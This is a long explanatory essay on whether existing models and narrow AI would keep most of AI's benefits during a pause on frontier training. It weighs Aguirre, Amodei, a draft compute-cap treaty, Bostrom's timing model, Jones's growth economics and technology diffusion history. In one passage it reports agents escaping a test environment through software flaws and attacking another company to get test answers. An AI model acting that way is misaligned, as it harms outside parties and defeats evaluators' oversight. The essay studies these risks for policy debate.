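# How much of AI's benefit existing models and narrow AI would preserve during a pause

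## What is the claim, and what would a pause leave running?

Most supporters of an AI pause use the term to mean a halt to training general AI models more capable than any that exist. Since at least 2023, people have called for pauses lasting from six months to several decades. Most of these people fear that humans will lose control of very capable systems, or that someone will use such systems to do great harm. A halt also has a downside, however large those dangers are, because AI already helps people write software, read medical scans and do research, and better AI would presumably help more.

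Many supporters argue that a pause would sacrifice little of AI's benefit. They say existing models can do far more than people currently use them for, and specialised systems could keep improving medicine and science while the largest training runs stop. Opponents reply that the greatest gains require systems that don't exist yet, and that people will die waiting for them.

### Training, inference, and narrow and general AI

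A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, has it make predictions, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-four zeros) would occupy a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, for roughly three weeks.

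After the main training run, developers do post-training, a further and usually smaller round of training that makes the raw predictor useful, for instance by rewarding it for programs that work or answers that people prefer. They then stop changing the weights. Users pay for inference, which means running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Halting frontier training, meaning runs intended to produce general models beyond the current best, does not in itself switch off anything that people already use.

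A pause also would not stop people from getting more out of a model without changing its weights. They can give it current documents to read when it answers (retrieval), or add software that gives it tools, a memory, checks and repeated attempts (scaffolding). A model that works through a long task this way, with little supervision, is called an agent.

Narrow AI does one kind of task. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Others include programs that read mammograms or play Go. General models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task through language, code or images. Many systems fall between the two, which matters for any rule that would stop one kind and allow the other.

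### The claim in its holders' versions

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that we "may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit if we stop short of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at everything).

Aguirre would block only systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He calls what remains Tool AI. It includes a bidding program in an online auction, which is autonomous but neither general nor highly capable, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly but does nothing else. With more caution, he would also allow smart general "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems at human level but not above it.

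Aguirre expects the loss to be small, first because current systems are already powerful and people have barely begun to exploit them. He adds that many systems that outperform humans at something are narrow and needed far less computing than any likely limit would allow. He expects companies that could no longer build bigger models to work on making smaller ones better and more specialised. He also argues that science does not need artificial scientists, because it has human ones who want good tools. He grants that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

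The argument depends heavily on the step about scientists, which is probably its most vulnerable. That step assumes that researchers are held back by a lack of better instruments. If medicine moves slowly because there are too few good researchers, or because each can follow up only a handful of ideas, then an AI that can stand in for a researcher adds something that no tool used by existing researchers will. Most of the disagreement over large medical gains is about whether this assumption holds.

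Aguirre has a second argument, which is easily confused with the first. If some enormous benefit turns out to need the kind of AI he would ban, humanity could still build that AI later, once it knew how to do so safely, and almost everyone would share in the result. A more general version is that material progress has limits and civilisation will reach them long before its history ends, so reaching them some years late loses very little of the total. Neither version helps a patient who dies during the wait. Both would also hold if today's models were worthless, so neither is evidence that today's models preserve most of the benefit.

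Some advocates go further and expect a well-aimed pause to speed up other fields, at least for a while. They consider only a small part of AI work dangerous, the use of AI to do the research that makes the next AI more capable (recursive self-improvement), and they don't see that danger in AI that proves theorems or predicts protein structures. They also think that progress follows spending, because a model gets good at whatever its developers buy data and practice tasks for. Large companies now spend on automated AI research and long coding tasks. If a pause banned that work, the advocates argue, its money, staff and chips would become available for biology or materials science. A race to self-improvement would instead draw resources away from those fields, since the leading companies could outbid everyone else for computing power. Even with a cap on the size of training runs, these advocates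 expect large gains from devoting a frontier-sized budget to a single science. They accept that progress in other fields would eventually fall behind what unrestrained AI would have brought.

How well a pause that allows narrow AI would work depends mostly on how far skill in one field carries over to others. If little carries over, a model trained intensively on biology loses little by being mediocre at everything else, and it is unlikely to learn to do AI research by accident. If much carries over, restrictions on general capability will also make models worse at biology, and specialist models may pick up the skills the pause was supposed to withhold. The claims that the scheme is safe and that it gives up little benefit therefore both assume that skill carries over poorly. The scheme also assumes that investors who funded a race to general AI would as readily fund narrow AI for work on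 enzymes and alloys.

Others want the whole field to switch from general models to narrow ones. They think AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than chatbots, and that many specialised systems, working with each other and with people, could eventually deliver nearly everything anyone wants. They concede that building all those systems might cost more than building one general system, and that together they would not match a superintelligence.

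The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027*, think AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform the world over twenty years on the scale of the internet. They also expect more capable AI to double the economy roughly every year by the mid-2030s. By that forecast, the benefit of frozen AI would be a modest fraction of what more capable AI could offer. Someone can therefore believe both that frozen AI would do an enormous amount of good and that a pause would forgo most of AI's potential benefit. Much of the argument over pausing seems to come from people who hold one of these beliefs and think it refutes the other.

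### What a pause starting in December 2026 would freeze

Which models count as "existing" depends on when the pause begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, recalls that when people first proposed a pause, in 2023, models could hold a conversation but could not act coherently as agents. A pause then would have preserved a useful writing aid and a promising demonstration of the technology.

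In four years, models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reports similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can finish on their own. That length grew exponentially for years, until the best models became too capable for METR's tests to measure. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment through previously unknown software flaws and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to the test. The incident is a main reason Amodei now wants to slow down, but it also suggests how much sustained, coordinated work these systems can do on more useful tasks.

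How much a pause would preserve therefore depends heavily on when it starts. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Each month without a pause adds to what a later pause would keep, and in that sense the claim becomes easier to defend. When Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people had only scratched the surface of current AI, he was describing considerably weaker systems.

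The best models of December 2026 are general and can work with considerable autonomy, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Some of these models may already be at the boundary Aguirre does not want AI to cross. If so, Tool AI in his sense would offer people less than they have today, and the loss would be larger than his 2025 estimate allowed for.

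### Those who reject it

Amodei is the most useful opponent of a pause to read closely, because he shares many of the worries behind it and has called for a slowdown himself. In his September essay he asks for "pacing", in which companies would take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In the November sequel he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

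Only the second of these reasons bears on what existing models would preserve, and Amodei supports it by describing how large AI's benefits could be. He expects AI to be capable of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. That is a good reason to care about delay, but he does not compare existing models with later ones, so his argument does not establish how much of the benefit is already within reach of the models Anthropic sells. He is also not a neutral judge of the question, because his company makes its money from frontier models.

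Amodei does accept some delay. He writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time well. His November proposals include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a markedly stronger model may help to develop later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest a delay of months, whereas some pause proposals would put off AI's benefits by decades.

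Lifland himself wants much more than that. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Many who signed the July 2026 letter in favour of pacing want less. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, says in a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. It would be a mistake to assume that these signers think existing models are sufficient.

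A business motive may also be at work. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the call for pacing may be sincere, but notes that it would also suit the leading companies, which could use the time to reduce the overhangs their advancing models have created. A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them to do. The wider the gap, the more benefit users could still gain from existing models during a pause.

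Kumar (2026), in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, an opinion article in TIME, opposes even pacing, a milder kind of slowdown. Ravi Kumar S is chief executive of Cognizant, which advises other companies on how to use AI. TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026) presents him as wanting AI to amplify human labour, not eliminate it. That is close to Aguirre's ideal of a tool in human hands, though Kumar opposes slowing AI development.

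### Four kinds of pause

The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they have different kinds of pause in mind. Four kinds come up often enough to distinguish. The last two are pauses only in a loose sense, since frontier training would continue under both, for years in one case.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What keeps running or improving |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | All further training, including post-training | Finished models as they are, with better scaffolding, retrieval and wider use |
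| Compute cap (the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues) | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards more capable general AI | Existing models, smaller training runs, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars |
| Ban on AI research by AI | The use of AI to design better AI | Research led by humans, new general models, and every other use of AI |
| Ceiling on capability (*AI 2040: Plan A*) | Fast self-improvement at once, and all advance beyond expert level once AI reaches it | Growth in capability until the mid-2030s, then mass use of expert-level AI |

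An inference-only pause is the hardest test of the claim, because every additional benefit would have to come from people making better use of models that get no further training. Few campaigners ask for such a pause, although much of the popular argument about underused models is implicitly based on one.

The compute cap has been drafted in the most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe. Their treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models would stay in use, and the draft explicitly exempts safe AI built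 for a particular application. The authors admit that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and they expect it may have to last for decades.

The draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. A developer training a new model under the treaty could use only a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 took, or a fifth as much as gpt-oss-120B. Ordinarily, better methods would soon close such a gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, which would erase a fourfold shortfall in about fifteen months. They want to prevent that, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient general training. They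 still expect that by the time any treaty takes effect, a model trained at the limit will be better than one trained with that much compute in 2025. Even so, the best general models would probably be, for a long time, the ones that existed when the treaty began, and new progress would have to come mostly from narrow AI.

A cap also needs a rule for post-training, which could decide whether existing models stay as they are during a pause. If a little extra training on a large existing model counts as a small run, people could go on adapting the best models to medicine, law or a new language. If it is added to the operations used to train the model originally, almost any adaptation of a frontier model would exceed the cap.

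A ban on AI research by AI would stop much less. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls this the biggest question in the pacing debate. If Amodei is right about what caused the recent acceleration, such a ban would return the field to roughly its pace before the summer of 2026, which was already fast. New general models would keep coming. It is then very plausible that the world would lose little in the next few years, but that is because most development would continue, and it has little to do with whether existing models are sufficient.

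Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, goes furthest in this direction. It proposes how the United States and China could agree to prohibit runaway AI self-improvement, open their AI research to each other, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the process reversible. AI would continue to improve at a more normal pace until the mid-2030s, then pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work. The pause could last indefinitely if nobody had learned how to make stronger AI safe. Otherwise, superintelligence would arrive around 2040. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest. Whatever they think of these numbers, few people would say that such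 a world lacked AI's benefits.

The claim is therefore close to true by construction under Plan A, but open to serious doubt under the draft treaty, and evidence for it under one does not transfer to the other. An advocate can't defend a cap at 10^24 FLOP by showing that the world would prosper with expert-level AI in every office. Nor can an opponent use the medical benefits of stronger general models to argue against a ceiling that those models would not reach for a decade.

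A pause might also restrict existing AI systems, even though their continued use is the one thing all four kinds seem to guarantee. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that can substantially automate AI research, they think the controls would have to cover inference as well as training. In 2025 they could treat that as a problem for later. Amodei says AI is now helping to build its successors at several companies, so a pause on Scher and colleagues' terms might begin by restricting some of the models whose continued use was supposed to keep the loss of benefits small.

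## How would one measure "most of the benefits"?

A pause would deprive people of some of AI's benefits in two ways. During the pause, they would go without whatever newer models would have done for them. After it ended, every later advance would still reach them later than it would have without the pause. These losses can differ greatly in size, and people often answer a claim about one with evidence about the other. Aguirre's remark that people have barely begun to exploit current AI mostly concerns the years of the pause. Amodei's father died a few years before his illness became curable, which shows the harm that a delayed advance can do.

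### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose existing models could provide 100 units of benefit a year if everyone used them fully. In year 1 people get 19 per cent of that, and the share rises by nine percentage points a year until it reaches 100 per cent. Without a pause, developers also release a new generation of models every year, each able to add 50 units a year. Use of each new generation starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year. A pause stops new releases for five years, after which they resume at the old rate.

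During those five years, existing models yield 19, 28, 37, 46 and 55 units, for a total of 185. New generations would have added another 100, so the pause preserves 185 of 285 units, or 65 per cent. Over fifteen years, it preserves 1,920 of 3,795 units, or 51 per cent. Of the 1,875 units lost, 1,775 are lost after the pause ends.

The 65 per cent figure results from slow uptake. Even the generation released in year 1 would have reached only 40 per cent of its potential by year 5, so people miss little by not having it. If use spreads in two years instead, existing models reach 55 per cent in year 1 and 100 per cent from year 2, and use of each new generation rises by 50 points a year. Existing models then yield far more than before, but the pause keeps only 455 of 855 units over the first five years, or 53 per cent, because new models would also have reached people quickly.

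| Time for use of a new generation to spread | Period | Units without a pause | Units with a five-year pause | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | First 5 years | 285 | 185 | 65% |
| Ten years | 15 years | 3,795 | 1,920 | 51% |
| Two years | First 5 years | 855 | 455 | 53% |
| Two years | 15 years | 6,355 | 3,480 | 55% |

This is a problem for a common form of the claim. Advocates often say that people could soon learn to get much more out of existing models, and that a pause would sacrifice little of AI's benefit. Both can be true, but the first supports the second less than it seems to, unless existing models would spread faster during a pause than new ones would have spread without it.

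The fifteen-year results depend mainly on the assumption that developers never catch up. They restart where they stopped and stay five generations behind, which eventually lowers the yearly benefit by 250 units permanently. If they could release all five missing generations in year 6, the pause would preserve 80 per cent of the benefit over fifteen years in the slow-uptake case. Even without catching up, the share preserved rises to 69 per cent over thirty years, because the yearly shortfall stays fixed while the yearly benefit grows. But that rise depends on each generation adding as much as the last. If the yearly benefit doubled every year, as the AI Futures Project expects the economy to do by the mid-2030s, a world five years behind would at any moment have about 3 per cent of the benefit it could have had.

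### Bostrom's argument about timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument about what people lose if superintelligence arrives late in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well they live. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

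He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent, so the 97 per cent figure depends on assuming a near-cure for ageing. By this measure existing models preserve almost none of AI's benefit, because nearly all of it is the 1,360 extra years of life, which no existing model can provide.

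Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk while people wait. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die during that year, counting only those who would have survived the launch. The best wait, in years, is (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]. Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research shrinks it, about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The yearly death rate is m before the launch and n afterwards, and he sets m at 2.5 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is eight months.

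The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shift a good deal as Bostrom adds assumptions, each on top of the ones before:

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
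| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future, favours caution because it shrinks the value of the centuries to be gained but hardly changes how bad it is to die soon. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. Very long waits come out best only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily, since a long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly and achieves little if research barely reduces it.

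Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once people can test the dangerous system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines loosely, and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. On this view, halting frontier training today would be too early. He does not claim that his calculations settle policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

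Part of Bostrom's analysis supports the case for a pause. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, they could wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten. So the better existing models and narrow AI are at medicine, the lower the risk of dying while waiting for stronger AI. He doubts that death rates would fall quickly, though, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most patients.

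### Is waiting asymmetric?

Aguirre's argument that almost everyone could still get the benefits later supports nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Keep The Future Human*, he calls the benefit of waiting asymmetric because rushing could end in an irreversible catastrophe.

Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on the length of the pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. More than 98 per cent of people would live to see the end of a two-year pause, but some 600 million would die during a ten-year one. If a treaty lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues expect theirs might, a large share of today's adults would die before it ended. The argument is therefore strong for short pauses but much weaker for long ones. It also depends on the pause ending, and Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become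 a permanent ban.

The same death rate points to a weakness in Bostrom's calculation. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts that delay has costs for people alive today but thinks Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is too high, and uses 0.75 per cent instead. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He says he has not fully traced the difference. It arises because Bostrom averages people's risk of death over a whole lifetime and applies that average from the first day. The world's population is fairly young, so few people die in any one year, and their risk rises as they age. Bostrom's method therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. With 0.75 per cent in Bostrom's formula, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year grows from eight months to about eleven years. Allowing for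 the rise in people's death rates during the wait would shorten it somewhat, but it would still be years.

Carlsmith also considers the risk that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the wait. He puts it at about 0.1 per cent a year. He thinks delay is worthwhile even if safe superintelligence would end both that risk and ordinary death, as long as each year of delay cuts the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If weaker AI tools lower death rates in the meantime, the case for delay gets stronger.

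Carlsmith supports restraint, but he says some of its advocates talk as though a pause would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1 per cent or less, without asking how fast the risk was falling. He also expects the trade-offs of relying on Aguirre's Tool AI to be more severe than Aguirre hopes, and thinks that permanently giving up the main benefits of superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe.

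### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists usually begin with income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth, which helps show what the growth is worth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

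A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by common estimates, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they would rather live longer than buy more. In Jones's calculation, society should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this case.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility, a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the same coefficient but a yearly risk of 2 per cent, it should not start at all. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster (a coefficient of 2 rather than 1), society should stop after four and a half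 years, having become 57 per cent richer and taken a 4 per cent risk.

Jones's second calculation, in which society faces a single extinction risk when it adopts the AI, bears more directly on what a pause would preserve. With a coefficient of 2, society should accept up to a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Faster growth alone raises total welfare by about 5 per cent, while faster growth and longer lives together raise it by about 41 per cent. By this measure, a pause would keep most of the benefit if it preserved the medical gains without the extra growth, but not if it preserved only the growth.

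*The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that option and, after a correction to the code in 2025, finds that some pause is best in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports Jones's main result: when the coefficient is above 1, a benevolent planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

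Jones also doubts that the largest income gains are close. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that work consists of many linked tasks, and that the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's summary of this work, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI adds only modestly to growth for at least that long, even though its capabilities improve very rapidly. In Jones's related work with Christopher Tonetti, as summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, explosive growth may come, but with a delay of 75 years.

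If these forecasts are right, people would give up little income during a short pause. The pause would still reduce income later, since growth would take off after, say, 80 years instead of 75. But anyone who discounts the future will give this later loss little weight, and many of the people it would affect have not yet been born.

### Lives, income or discoveries, and whose

The "units" in the worked example could be income, lives or discoveries, and the choice affects how serious a loss is. Losing income to a short delay does mostly modest harm in rich countries, for the reason Jones gives. Economists place a much higher value on lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than annual national income per person. At that rate, a treatment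 that cut someone's risk of dying by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000.

The deaths caused by a five-year pause would also come mostly in later decades, as treatments arrived five years behind schedule. Even without the pause, a model trained next year would save few patients in those five years, because any drug it helped find would still be in trials. A count that stopped when the pause ended would therefore miss nearly all of the deaths.

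Discoveries show the opposite pattern. A proof or a new material counts as soon as someone finds it, whether or not anyone uses it. With no lag for uptake, the hypothetical five-year pause would keep only 500 of 1,250 units, or 40 per cent. But delayed discoveries are usually still made, and getting a theorem five years late does little harm compared with the same delay to a drug, which some patients may die waiting for.

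Old, ill and poor people would lose most from waiting. Bostrom argues that they should want superintelligence sooner than young and comfortable people do, because they are more likely to die before it arrives or have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for superintelligence moves earlier. He rejects the view that seventy years is a full life, which would favour longer waits, partly because most very old patients in one hospital study would give up hardly any of their remaining time for better health. Jones similarly finds that people with low incomes have more reason to gamble on growth, since extra consumption benefits them more.

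Future generations have the opposite interest. Someone born in 2150 would hardly notice that AI had arrived five years late, but would never exist if it had killed everyone. Bostrom deliberately leaves these people out, and Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission". Counting them makes the losses from almost any short pause look small, even if existing models were worth very little to the people waiting.

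## How long do new technologies take to reach their users?

In the worked example, a five-year pause preserved more of AI's benefit during those five years if new models spread slowly. The diffusion lag is the delay between a technology becoming available and its wide, effective use. It lasted decades for several of the most important technologies of the past.

### Factories and telephones

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the power for driving machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors provided about 78 per cent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

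The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to owners' existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine typically turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. But that usually meant building a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked.

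For about three decades, output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the faster growth partly to the electric motor and partly to other changes. Electricity had become much cheaper as power stations grew, wages had risen sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and firms were investing heavily in new plant. This history mostly supports the claim about a pause, because factories in 1900 needed cheap power and a new layout much more than a better motor.

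The history of the telephone exchange is less encouraging. A switch that could connect calls without an operator existed by 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators, on an island off California, until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines this case partly because the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply. AT&T had capital, enormous scale and capable managers, and it made its own equipment.

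They find two main causes. The first is that operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did, including its billing, prices and equipment, and AT&T had to change all of these before automatic switching was worth having. This helps explain why it waited until 1919. The company then automated over half of the network by 1940, as they report in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), but the rest took almost four more decades. The second cause is that automatic switches at first paid for themselves only in large exchanges. They spread to smaller ones as the technology improved and local markets grew, so AT&T waited partly because the switch was not yet good enough. If engineers had stopped improving it in 1920, many small towns might have kept their operators much longer.

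Some technologies spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which farmers and doctors could use without changing much else in their work. Some uses of AI also require little change, such as adding a fraud detector to a bank's existing payment system. But a firm that wants AI to run its purchasing has to rebuild its purchasing department.

### What the averages measure

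Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag has long been shrinking. In a 2008 version of the paper, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster. An update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years, with 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some recent technologies still arrived slowly, including electric cars (37 years) and solar power (56 years).

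These figures estimate when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it well. The starting dates are also debatable. For electric cars, the count starts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. The 4G data include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. A chatbot that anyone with a browser can open arrives with almost no lag, so the 45-year average is a poor guide to AI. The lag that matters for a pause is the one between arrival and intensive use. Fink and colleagues find that even after developing economies adopt a technology, they use it about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do.

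### The productivity J-curve

When firms adopt a new technology, their measured productivity often falls before it rises, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. In an example with invented numbers, a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm then assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI by cleaning up records, writing new procedures and training colleagues. For two years it makes only 90 units a year with the same payroll, so its measured productivity is 10 per cent lower. The ten employees produced something valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count better procedures as output.

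In the third year they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 130 units. Measured productivity jumps by somewhat more than it should, because the statistics also leave out the new procedures as capital the firm is using. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Feigenbaum and Gross summarise the finding similarly, saying that the need for intangible investment can delay the measured gains from a technology and lead to a later take-off.

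If AI follows this pattern, weak productivity figures at the start of a pause would not show that existing models could bring little benefit. Firms that had already paid to reorganise would see the returns during the pause, and they might find it easier to plan around a model that would not change for years. The early dip in the J-curve is only weak evidence of later gains, though, because a technology with no gains to come would produce the same dip.

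### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect the transformation to take decades.

They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider adjustment of organisations, laws and norms. In a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan says that benchmarks measure invention, studies of a product's usefulness measure innovation, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure diffusion. Record benchmark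 scores therefore don't show how far the other three stages have progressed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest lags where mistakes are dangerous. Complex, opaque models are hard to test for every situation, so their use has to expand slowly. Their example, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. *The deployment has already happened* cites an estimate by Workum and colleagues that fewer than 2 per cent of published AI algorithms for intensive care are used in patient care, mainly because hospitals lack the necessary governance and infrastructure. A better model would presumably have caught more sepsis, but a hospital would still have had to test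 it on its own patients to find out.

They think better models will not remove most of these barriers. In a September 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that earlier software has already sped up the parts of most jobs that AI is now used for, and that the remaining delays often come from regulation or some other outside constraint. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They add that in law and scientific research, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo each other, with little gain to society.

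Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a pause. They think AI's risks are manageable without drastic interventions, which they say would do harm if AI is a normal technology. But if their account of diffusion is correct, it is among the best evidence that a pause of a few years would sacrifice little of AI's benefit. People can accept that account and still reject their view of the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson does roughly this. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

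### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

Unlike electrification, AI requires no new equipment for most users, so a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is finished. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a model is different from using it well.

They particularly dislike a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. They point out that social networks are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix charged a subscription for what was at first a limited catalogue. They also note that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later, and infer that growth slows once an app runs out of curious early adopters.

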